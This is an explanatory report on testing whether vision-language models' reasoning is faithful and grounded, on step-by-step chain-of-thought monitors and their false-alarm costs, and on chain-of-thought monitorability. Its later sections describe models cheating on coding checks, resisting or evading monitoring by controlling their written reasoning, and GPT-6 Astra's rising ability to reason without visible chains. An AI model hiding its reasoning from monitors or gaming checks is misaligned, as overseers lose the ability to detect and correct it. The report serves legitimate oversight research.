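Explanations that the models wrote after answering scored higher, at 0.30 and 0.26. An explanation written afterwards cannot have caused the answer, so the test evidently measures only whether the text names what mattered to the answer, not whether the model reasoned as it wrote. Noise may also explain part of the difference. In a check on 500 photographs with Qwen3.5-9B, having the editor redraw the picture without removing anything changed 8.0% of answers when the model reasoned first and 3.6% when it answered first. Removing an object changed 13.8% and 9.4%, respectively.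 More than half of the changes when the model reasoned first could therefore come from redrawing the image or from ordinary variation in the reasoning chains, and such random variation lowers a correlation.

A simpler score can make a model's reasoning look more faithful than it is, so a buyer should ask how a product's faithfulness was measured. Under this score, an explanation fails only if removing an object changes the model's top answer and the explanation doesn't mention that object. Every model scored at least 0.86 when it reasoned before answering, because most removals don't change the top answer and so can't count as failures. On SNLI-VE, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.92, so about 8% of pairs were failures. If its answers changed in 13.8% of all pairs, as they did in the sample of 500, its reasoning left out the object in more than half of the pairs where the answer changed.

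The study has two further limits. A manual check of 141 examples found that 12% had a faulty edit or description. The researchers also switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could and used prompted explanations instead, so the scores don't cover the long chains of reasoning that reasoning-trained models produce by default.

### Taking away the scan

The most drastic change is to remove the image altogether. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with questions from two medical journals, *NEJM* and *JAMA*, that pair a short case description with a scan, photograph or slide. They also picked 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, and 40 for which they could substitute an image that made a different option correct. These are the results for GPT-5, one of six models they tested:

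| Change | Questions | Accuracy with original image | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA*, image removed | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| *NEJM*, image removed | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| *NEJM* questions that need the image, image removed | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| *NEJM*, image swapped | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The case descriptions explain much of the accuracy that remains on *JAMA*, but not GPT-5's 37.7% on the 175 questions, where guessing would give 20%. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, accuracy without the image fell to exactly 20%. GPT-5 had apparently been relying on familiar combinations of question and options, perhaps learned from copies of the quizzes in its training data. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on these questions without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response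 in a clinic.

In the swap test, GPT-5 chose the option that matched the new image about half the time. Gu and colleagues read the fall in accuracy as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers, though they acknowledge some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. The result also shows that the image often affects the answer, since a model that ignored it could not have chosen the matching option so often.

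A model's written reasoning gives little sign that an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images that they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When given instructions typical of benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Four of these frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy across six benchmarks without seeing any images. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in this reasoning and those in reasoning based on real images. If a medical scan fails to upload, the model's reasoning could therefore still describe a tumour in detail.

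*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) replaced the image with a blank one of the same size and told an unnamed frontier model that it could decline to answer. The 60 questions came from the Italian medical licensing examination and were all chosen as requiring image interpretation. The model had earlier answered 38 of them correctly in all ten runs with the image and all ten without it, and only four needed the image for a correct answer. In the new test, the model's responses to 35 of the 60 questions mentioned that the image was blank, but 29 of those responses still gave a confident answer. An automatic alarm triggered by such remarks would be useful to an operator, though it would have missed the other 25 cases.

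Asking the model whether it is sure does not reveal whether it had visual evidence for its answer. After one such challenge, it changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. On the 38 questions it could answer with either image, persistent questioning and a made-up consensus of specialists together left 100 final answers different from the initial ones, and 99 of those went from right to wrong.

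### What an intervention can prove

If a researcher changes one thing and the answers change more than they do between identical runs, that thing influenced the answers. The comparison is needed because a model's answers can vary even when nothing is changed. When Felizzi and colleagues ran the same 60 questions twice under the same conditions, 3 answers differed with the image and 5 with a blank one. Each test shows only the effect of the kind of change made. A blank image, a shuffled one and another patient's scan remove different information, so *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares five conditions: the real image, no image, a blank, shuffled pixels and a similar but wrong image.

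An unchanged answer proves much less. Suppose the label and the pharmacist's note both lead to 10 mg. A model that normally relies on the label may use the note when the label is missing and still give the same answer. The same could be true of the 38 examination questions. The text was enough to answer them, but the model may still have used the scan when it was there. The misleading hints and the swapped images make the two sources conflict, which shows which one the model follows in that case, but not which one it uses in an ordinary case where they agree.

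Interventions can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Asadi and colleagues asked a model the same questions in two ways, both without the image. Accuracy was markedly lower when they told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked as if an image were there. Telling a model that the image is missing would therefore lead a tester to underestimate how much the model can get from the text.

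Even when the image clearly affects the answer, the chain may not describe that effect correctly. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* used shuffled images to show that image content contributed to the models' scores. It warns that descriptions generated from the text alone can be right by chance and earn high ratings from radiologists. A test of faithfulness has to establish what influenced the answer and then check whether the chain includes it. The hint and object-removal experiments do both, but their results are averages over many questions. An operator can use them to judge how far to trust a model's chains in general, but not to determine whether the chain for one patient's scan is faithful.

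These tests are also too expensive to run on more than a sample of cases. The hint experiment needed 20 responses per question for each hint, plus the monitors' readings. A pharmacy could test a few hundred labels a month this way, but hardly every label it processes.

### Whether training can help

Training rewards may be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues argue that models learn to zoom in without using the result because they are rewarded for producing a crop, whatever it shows. In their experiments, rewarding zooming regardless of content caused a collapse in the share of crops that contained enough information to answer the question. Their alternative gives a reward only if another VLM can answer correctly from the crops alone. The reward is larger for smaller crops, since the model could otherwise request the whole image.

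This worked well on V\* Bench. GPT-4o judged that the crops supported the model's answer in 61% of cases, compared with 26% for Pixel-Reasoner, and that they were sufficient for a correct answer in 76%, compared with 41%. On the 8K images the improvements were smaller, from 22% to 29% and from 34% to 45%. These measures are similar to what the training rewarded, so some improvement is unsurprising. They also measure what the crops contain, which is closer to grounding than to faithfulness.

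The intervention results are a better test, and they are mixed. Replacing the crops now lowered accuracy on V\* Bench by a statistically significant 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner. But the effect of altering the text grew in proportion, and was about five times as large as the effect of replacing the crops in both models. On HR-Bench, the average effect of replacing the crops was still not significant.

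Other training methods reward accurate references to the image more directly. *V-Rubrics* (2026) breaks reference answers into single claims and scores the model on visual accuracy, consistent reasoning and following instructions. On about 50,000 examples, this worked better than rewarding only the final answer. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) has the model mark each important object with a box or a point and rewards correct marks. This helped most on spatial questions when the model used boxes. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) gives the model examples of well-grounded reasoning before reinforcement learning, and reports both higher accuracy and reasoning that stays closer to the image.

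These results are good evidence that training can improve grounding, and better grounding makes a chain easier to check against the picture, including for monitors that score each step. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a model can mark every object correctly and still take its answer from the note. The most direct evidence about faithfulness is that reasoning-trained models mentioned misleading hints more often than instruction-tuned ones, which at least gives a monitor something to find. Improving accuracy won't necessarily improve faithfulness, since Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between the two.

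## Checking each reasoning step while the model runs

A second model can read the chain of thought once, while the first model is still working. This takes far less compute than tests that change the image or the prompt, and it can be done for every request. The second model can check validity and, if it also gets the image, grounding, but it cannot establish faithfulness.

### A definition of safe reasoning

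In March 2026, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, presented the Reasoning Safety Monitor, which reads text only and stops the model at the first error it finds. They argue that filters for harmful or false answers leave the reasoning itself unprotected, and they call a chain of thought safe if it has three properties:

- **Logical consistency:** every step fits the question and all earlier steps, without contradictions, unsupported inferences or invalid moves.
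- **Computational efficiency:** the length of the chain is in proportion to the difficulty of the question, without repeated or pointless steps.
- **Manipulation resistance:** the chain reflects the model's own inference from the question, and text planted by an attacker does not divert it.

Of the definition's three conditions, logical consistency is close to validity, manipulation resistance overlaps with stability and faithfulness, and efficiency has no counterpart among the five properties of reasoning integrity. The definition omits grounding, so a reasoning chain that misreads the label can still meet all three conditions.

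Wang and colleagues divide violations into nine types by the stage at which they occur. The last column of the table shows how many of the 50 errors of each type the best version of the monitor located in their main test.

| Stage | Error type | Example with the medicine label | Located, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | Misinterpretation | Halves the dose when the user asked for double | 47 |
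| Understanding the question | Missing constraint | Ignores the user's condition that the total must stay below 8 mg | 21 |
| Understanding the question | Symbol mapping error | Writes "double the dose" as d + 2 | 38 |
| Reasoning | Logical fallacy | "Doses above 12 mg need approval. This one needs approval, so it is above 12 mg." | 50 |
| Reasoning | Calculation error | Doubles 5 and gets 12 | 46 |
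| Reasoning | Inconsistency | Gives the printed dose as 5 mg in one step and 8 mg in another | 48 |
| Managing the process | Reasoning loop | Repeats "Wait, let me check the label again" without end | 47 |
| Managing the process | Goal deviation | Turns to side effects and never returns to the dose | 49 |
| Managing the process | Premature conclusion | States an answer without any working | 46 |

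Annotators marked the faulty steps in 4,155 chains to measure how often these errors occur. Only 1,044 of the chains came from ordinary attempts at maths problems, while the other 3,111 came from models under attack. Because 2,294 of those involved the same kind of attack, the overall totals are a poor guide to normal use. In the ordinary chains for competition problems, logical fallacies made up 35% of errors and calculation errors 25%, while the three process errors together made up less than 2%. Under attack, process errors were often the most common, so a sudden run of loops or wandering chains is some reason to suspect tampering.

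### Stopping a chain at its first error

The monitor treats each blank line in the chain as the end of a step. It sends the question and all the steps so far to an ordinary language model, which checks only the newest step against the nine error types listed in its instructions. This checking model returns, in a fixed format, whether there is an error, its type, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty text and a short explanation. If it reports an error, the software stops the model being monitored. The instructions exempt guesses and questions such as "Maybe X is true", because trying out ideas is a normal part of reasoning.

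The main test used 450 chains with at least one error each, 50 for each error type. The score is the share of chains in which the monitor identified the step with the first error. Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, at 87.11% (392 chains). Two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both scored 83.56%, and GPT-4o scored 68.67%. For comparison, a model trained to rate the steps of mathematical solutions scored 68%, and a prompt that asked GPT-4o to look for factual errors scored 36%.

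The equal mix of error types did not inflate the result, since weighting them by their frequency in the competition problems gives about 88%. Missing constraints were harder to detect, probably because an omission leaves no wrong sentence to find. The list of error types helped Gemini-3-Flash a lot. Without it, the model scored 63% and found only one of the 50 loops. With the list, GPT-4o gained less than three points overall and got worse at finding fallacies and inconsistencies.

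Locating the first error in a chain is a stricter test than flagging that the chain contains one. If the monitor flags the step after the first error, that counts as a failure in the test, but in deployment the chain would still stop before the answer. The monitor could therefore flag more than 87% of faulty chains.

The monitor with Gemini-3-Flash wrongly flagged two of 193 error-free chains, a false-positive rate of 1.04%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.7%. The prompt about factual errors flagged 84% of the same chains, which would make it useless in practice.

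Wang and colleagues also ran the monitor during live attacks. On 100 school maths questions, two kinds of attack that steer a model towards a wrong answer succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 in 78% and 30% of cases. With the monitor, the figures fell to 0% and 3%. But an attack counts as successful only if the model gives a wrong answer, so a monitor that stopped every chain would score 0% even though users would get no answers. The live tests used GPT-4o as the monitor, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for that version.

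According to the paper's abstract, the monitor is resilient against attackers who adapt to it. However, the tests used only existing attacks that were not adapted to the monitor, and the discussion of limitations leaves both adaptive attackers and images to future work.

### Comparing each step with the image

Some evidence suggests that catching a misreading early is worthwhile. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports that a multimodal model's answer almost never contains hallucinations when its reasoning contains none. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) found a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in the reasoning and in the answers of R1-Onevision-7B, a VLM trained to reason. This does not prove that the written reasoning caused the wrong answers, since one misreading could produce both, but even then a hallucination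 in the reasoning would give early warning of a wrong answer.

The method that Uppaal and colleagues published in December 2025 builds on their division of a chain into perception steps and reasoning steps. A VLM judge first describes the image, then labels each sentence as one type or the other, and decides whether each perception step matches the image. The result is the Unfaithful Perception Rate:

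UPR = perception steps that misdescribe the image / all perception steps

Despite its name, UPR measures grounding. If a reasoning chain about the label makes four statements about what is printed on it and one is wrong, the chain's UPR is 25%.

To repair a chain, the method works as follows:

1. The VLM writes its reasoning.
2. A detector, which is another VLM, looks for the first perception step that misdescribes the image in a way that matters to the question.
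3. The software cuts the chain there and tells the first VLM that its last sentence describes the image incorrectly. The VLM rewrites that sentence only.
4. The detector checks the new sentence. If it fails, the VLM tries again, up to three times in total.
5. The VLM continues from the rewritten sentence, and the detector checks the continuation in the same way.

The detector checks a stretch of reasoning after the model has finished it, and the method acts before the user receives an answer. The Reasoning Safety Monitor instead interrupts the model while it is reasoning. Uppaal and colleagues tested their method on four 7-billion-parameter VLMs, all trained from the same Qwen model. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector and Claude 4 Sonnet to measure the results.

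| Model | Test set | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% | 2.3% | 50.7% | 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% | 3.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

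The UPR fell by more than half in every case. The accuracy gains on MMEvalPro and HallusionBench are also fairly convincing, because these benchmarks have 2,200 and 1,000 questions. MMVP has only 300, so OpenVLThinker's loss of three points amounts to nine answers and could be due to chance.

The detector sent 5,532 steps back for rewriting, and 2,217 of them (40%) still failed after three attempts. The first attempt fixed 2,096, the second 794 and the third 425. Uppaal and colleagues write that over 90% of unfaithful steps are corrected within three attempts, but their counts give 60%. They suggest that in the remaining cases the VLM cannot see the detail well enough to describe it. According to their algorithm, the last failed sentence stays in the chain and the model continues from it.

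How far UPR falls depends heavily on the detector. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps on MMVP, its UPR fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%. With the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, UPR fell to 2.1%, close to the 1.7% with Claude, but accuracy dropped to 32%.

### How well judges agree with people

All these rates depend on the judge being right. Uppaal and colleagues compared several judges with two human annotators, both co-authors, on 300 chains. They measured agreement by intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, and treated values above 0.6 as acceptable. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.93 for the number of perception steps in a chain. For the number of unfaithful perception steps, it scored only 0.69, and 0.56 on the school science questions.

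Even 0.69 overstates what the comparison shows about single steps, because the annotators and the judge only had to agree on the number of unfaithful steps. Suppose one step in a chain incorrectly gives a label's colour as blue and another correctly gives the dose as 5 mg. A judge that accepts the colour and rejects the dose gets both steps wrong but still correctly counts one unfaithful step. A repair system that acted on this verdict would rewrite the correct dose.

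Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored much higher when tested as a detector, reaching 97.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, but the labels treated as correct in that test came from Claude 4 Sonnet. The score therefore shows that the two Claude models nearly always agree with each other. Each agrees only moderately with people.

MuRGAt, a benchmark of questions about video and audio, provides a more detailed comparison. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, had people examine 80 answers from four models. The models had to cite the moment in the recording that supported each claim. An automatic judge then went through the same stages as the people did:

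- **Deciding which sentences can be checked against the recording.** The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, which is the average of its accuracy on checkable and uncheckable sentences.
- **Splitting each checkable sentence into single facts.** "The man in red opens the left door" contains several claims, and one of them may be false.
- **Deciding whether the cited evidence supports each fact.** The best F1 score was 73.1.

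For whole answers, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, compared with 0.35 when a model simply rated each answer from 1 to 5. Breaking the task into small questions clearly helps. But the high figure comes largely from the easy part, judging whether checkable sentences had a citation at all, where the correlation was 0.97. A monitor's job is closer to deciding whether the citations were relevant, where the correlation was 0.65, and whether they were sufficient, where it was 0.59.

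Judges that examine the steps a model writes also miss any important steps it leaves out. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) presents CRYSTAL, a benchmark that compares a model's steps with reference steps for 6,372 questions about images. GPT-5 wrote an average of 5.3 steps per question, while the references had 11.6. Although 92.5% of GPT-5's steps matched a reference step, they covered only 48% of the reference steps. Nineteen of the 20 models showed the same pattern. Some of the missing steps may have been unnecessary, since the four other VLMs that wrote the references were given the correct answer.

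CRYSTAL automatically matches steps that are similar in meaning. In a check of 100 pairs, the software proposed 53 matches, and a human rejected 16 of them. The human agreed with the software on the other 84 pairs. Barrios and Jin deliberately chose many borderline pairs, so the error rate in normal use should be lower. However, false matches make chains look better than they are. Sentence similarity is also likely to be a poor test of readings, because "The label reads 5 mg" and "The label reads 8 mg" differ by only one character.

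### Judges that share the model's blind spots

A judge model can misread a smudged digit in the same way as the model it is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share an architecture. The overlap was also greater between more accurate models, so pairing the best available model with the best available judge does not solve the problem.

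Adding judges helps less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges. For n judges with average correlation ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5. No number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Using a cheap judge first and an expensive one for difficult cases runs into the same obstacle. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the cheaper judges it tested were wrong in largely the same places as language models, so combining the two brought little improvement.

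These studies mainly concern judgments of text, and judging images adds further difficulties. *VIABLE* (2026) inserted 12 types of failure into answers meant to help visually impaired people, then tested VLM judges on them. The best open judge identified the type of failure in only 24.6% of cases. GPT-5.4, the strongest judge overall, identified both failures in only 20.6% of answers that contained two, and it preferred its own answer to the reference answer 94.2% of the time. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) also found significant blind spots in VLM judges and warns against relying on these judges alone.

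*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) points to one cause that an operator can address. The judges made little use of the image and favoured answers that sounded informative over answers that were true. In one example, a VLM asked directly about a picture correctly answered that a name could not be determined from it, but when acting as judge it chose an answer that supplied a name. For the medicine label, it may therefore be better to ask the second model "What dose is printed here?" before it sees the chain, and have ordinary software compare the two readings. Uppaal and colleagues' instruction to describe the image first is a weaker version of this check and raised agreement with people slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69. Reading the label independently would not help with the smudge, because it misleads both models.

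### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 0.1% of the reasoning chains are bad, and the monitor catches 87% of the bad chains but also flags 1% of the sound ones. These rates are hypothetical, though the last two resemble the results for the Reasoning Safety Monitor. The monitor would catch 870 of the 1,000 bad chains and flag 9,990 of the 999,000 sound ones, so only 870 of its 10,860 alarms, or 8%, would be real.

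In general, if π is the share of bad chains, s the share of them that the monitor catches and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

| Bad chains | False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 870 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 870 | 999 | 47% |
| 1% | 1% | 8,700 | 9,900 | 47% |
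| 10% | 1% | 87,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The same monitor can therefore be nearly useless in one service and excellent in another. Most alarms would be real on difficult image questions like those in the table of repair results, where 7% to 22% of perception steps were wrong. A service that reads clean printed labels would be closer to the first row.

Published tests are too small for an operator to know which row applies. If the true false-positive rate of the Reasoning Safety Monitor is between 0.1% and 3.7%, the service in the first row would get between about 1,000 and 37,000 false alarms a day. For half of its alarms to be real, the rate would have to be below 0.087%. To show this with 95% confidence, the operator would need to test about 3,400 sound chains without a false alarm, whereas Wang and colleagues used 193.

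It also matters whether a rate refers to whole chains or to steps. The 1.04% is per chain. If a monitor instead raises a false alarm on 1% of sound steps, and these alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a chain of 30 steps is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

In the example, this would mean about 260,000 false alarms a day. To keep the false-alarm rate for a 30-step chain at 1%, the monitor could flag only about one sound step in 3,000. False alarms may cluster in chains with an unusual style, which would lower the 26%. But a rate measured on short maths solutions may still greatly underestimate the rate for reasoning-trained models, whose chains can be far longer.

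Missed errors are even harder to count. In the first row, 130 bad chains a day pass without an alarm, or about one in every 7,600 that pass. A person who checked 1,000 of the passing chains at random would most likely find no bad ones.

### The cost of a second reader

Each call to the Reasoning Safety Monitor includes all the earlier steps. For a chain of 30 steps with 100 tokens each, the first call covers 100 tokens of reasoning and the last covers 3,000, for a total of 46,500. The monitor reads more than 15 times as much as the model wrote, not counting the question and instructions. Including an image of 784 visual tokens in every call would add 23,520 tokens. Serving software can avoid much of the repeated processing by storing its results for the part of the input that stays the same. But the monitor still has to write 30 verdicts, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead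 could limit its use on a large scale.

Giving the judge a smaller copy of the image saves computation, but the copy may not have enough detail for the judge to read the digit it is checking. Some detectors avoid a second reading by using the first model's internal activations, as in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

A monitor that runs in parallel should add little delay, because it can check one step while the model writes the next. During one kind of attack, responses from DeepSeek-V3.2 took 1.04 times as long as normal. In other attacks, the monitor saved time by stopping the model early. In the most extreme case, it cut a runaway chain from 428 seconds to less than 4. All these measurements come from attacks, and Wang and colleagues do not report the delay for sound chains, which never stop early.

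Splitting the text into steps at blank lines can also fail. One model got stuck in a loop and wrote no blank lines, so the monitor received the entire loop as a single step. The monitor detected the loop but used up its output limit quoting the faulty text, and the response took 50 seconds instead of 42 without a monitor. Starting a new check after a fixed number of tokens would prevent this.

Uppaal and colleagues give no timings. They describe the extra work as bounded because rewrites are limited to three, but that limit applies to each step. A chain in which four steps each use all three rewrites would need 12 rewrites and 12 checks, plus the new continuations.

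Making a reasoning chain easier to check can make the answers less accurate. On a set of video questions in MuRGAt, methods that forced the model to follow a structured plan and tie each claim to evidence raised the grounding score by an average of 9.6 points but lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. Citations also don't guarantee better evidence, since some models that could not process sound still cited the audio track in up to 31.6% of their references.

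### What to do after an alarm

Stopping the model is the simplest response, and it suits runaway chains, which waste computation and seldom end in a useful answer. For other errors, stopping can also block many answers whose reasoning was sound. At the hypothetical rates above, the service would withhold 9,990 such answers a day to block 870 bad ones. This may be acceptable when the model recommends drug doses, but hardly when it captions photos.

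Sending every alarm to a person is also expensive. At one minute each, 10,860 alarms a day take 181 hours to review, which is full-time work for about 23 people. A second automatic monitor could screen the alarms first. If it had the same error rates as the first monitor and its errors were independent, it would confirm 757 of the true alarms and only 100 of the false ones, so 88% of the remaining alarms would be real. If it repeated half of the first monitor's false alarms, only 13% would be real. An operator should therefore measure how much the two monitors' errors overlap before relying on the pair.

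Rewriting the faulty step inconveniences the user less, since a false alarm may lead only to a harmless rewording. But Uppaal and colleagues tell the model that its sentence is wrong, which is untrue after a false alarm. This may pressure the model into giving up a correct reading. When Felizzi and colleagues challenged a model about its examination answers, it often gave up correct ones. A neutral request to read the label again, preferably from an enlarged crop, avoids suggesting that the first reading was wrong.

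Each retry also gives an error another chance to get past the detector. If the model cannot read a label and gives a wrong dose every time, and the detector independently catches each wrong dose with 87% probability, the chance that at least one of three rewrites passes is 1 − 0.87³, or 34%. If the misreadings are identical, the detector may well reject all three, which is the better outcome as long as the service then stops. When the last attempt fails, an operator could treat the label as unreadable and send it to a pharmacist instead of letting the model continue from the rejected sentence.

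## How readable the reasoning of frontier models has remained

A monitor that reads the chain of thought is useful only while the chain contains evidence of what the model is doing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations described readable reasoning as an unusual opportunity to oversee AI systems, but warned that it might not last. They asked developers of frontier models to consider how their decisions affect it.

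OpenAI has since tested its models several times. The results were encouraging in December 2025 and March 2026, but much less so in September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. Judging by OpenAI's descriptions, none of the tests required a model to read an image.

### Defining and scoring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is doing harm. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. A model that reasons openly in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French. Monitorability also doesn't require a faithful chain of thought. If a model mentions a pharmacist's note whenever its answer comes from that note, a monitor can detect the note's influence even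 if the rest of the chain is invented.

The score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) are the same as sensitivity and specificity, so this is the score Sánchez Villegas and colleagues used for their hint monitors.

The product does not depend on how common the property is, so it can be used to compare a model that often cheats fairly with one that rarely does. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of cheating runs and clears 99% of honest ones. Its g-mean² is always 0.98, but its F1 score is 0.99 if half of the runs involve cheating and only 0.66 if 1% do. But an operator cannot tell from g-mean² how many alarms will be real.

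Scoring a monitor requires knowing what the model did, and Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test to find out. In an intervention test, they add something to the prompt and calculate its total effect, as Sánchez Villegas and colleagues did with hints. If a model picks the hinted option in 25% of runs without the hint and 85% with it, the hint must account for at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags at least that share gets a true positive rate (TPR) of 1, and one that flags less gets a proportionally lower rate.

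This rule can overrate a monitor. If the model in the example follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint actually causes 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get a perfect score. The problem is smaller when the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, so Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

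A process test uses problems with only a few known solutions. One example asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts found three ways to solve it. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly used one of the three, and the monitor has to find it in the chain of thought. A wrong answer doesn't show that the model used none of them, because the model may have used one and made an arithmetic error. These tests therefore have no reliable negatives, so Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate (TNR) to 1.

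In an outcome-property test, it must be possible to tell what happened from the result itself. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes all the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to recognise this.

Across all the tests, most frontier models were fairly easy to monitor, and longer chains of thought generally made monitoring easier. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answer. During reinforcement learning of two OpenAI models, monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, though it dipped considerably in one of them. However, all the monitors were OpenAI models, and they may have read the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily than that of competitors' models.

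The score in one test also mostly reflected noise, because the intervention had almost stopped affecting the answers by the end of training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of their test data in April, along with a new filter for such cases, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

### What longer reasoning costs

If longer chains of reasoning are easier to monitor, an operator can improve monitoring by having a model reason for longer. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning at length could often match a larger model reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. They call the extra computation, and the small loss of ability that sometimes comes with it, a "monitorability tax".

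The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the model's size. For example, a model with a quarter of the parameters that needed ten times as many tokens would use 2.5 times the computation, and the user would probably wait longer. An operator might accept this for drug doses but not for photo captions. Developers, however, have an incentive to shorten the chains because that makes every request cheaper.

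Extra computation can also go to the monitor. Letting a weak monitor reason for longer improved its results, and the gain was larger when it could read the model's chain of thought. In a preliminary experiment, asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the replies helped in many of the tests. But these replies, like any explanation written after an answer, are not a record of how the model reached that answer.

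### Why a model should be bad at editing its reasoning

Monitoring could also fail if a model learned to disguise its reasoning. OpenAI looks for an early sign of this by measuring chain-of-thought controllability, a model's ability to change its written reasoning on instruction. For example, the model might have to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

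A low score is reassuring because these instructions are so simple. A model that cannot keep a single word out of its reasoning will probably struggle to keep a plan out of it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reports that 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives the same range, but The Decoder gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's maximum applies to "any current frontier model we tested", which may exclude that older model. When the instructions were about the final answer, the models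 followed them 38% to 69% of the time, so they evidently understood what to do.

Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning than smaller ones. Longer reasoning chains and reinforcement learning both reduced this control, and reinforcement learning cut one small open model's control score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by at most four percentage points.

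OpenAI acknowledges that following a user's instruction is only a stand-in for a model hiding something on its own initiative. A low score also offers no protection if the model can do the task without writing out any reasoning, because it has nothing to disguise.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, reports a large increase in both abilities. It includes separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The last column gives the model's time horizon for competition maths when it had to answer without any written reasoning. The time horizon is the length of problem, measured in human working time, that the model solves half the time.

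| Model | Controllability in OpenAI's test, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | Controllability in AISI's test | Time horizon without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% | 30.9 minutes |

Scores depend on the length of the chain because a longer chain offers more chances to slip. OpenAI's earlier score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking is for chains of 10,000 characters (very roughly 2,500 tokens), so it is not comparable with the first column. AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if some of the problems appeared in Astra's training. Even if the figure were much lower, Astra could still easily do everyday tasks such as doubling a dose without a chain of thought.

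OpenAI also repeated the tests of Guan and colleagues. Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths, as did monitors given everything. Monitors given only the actions did better. The decline occurred mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

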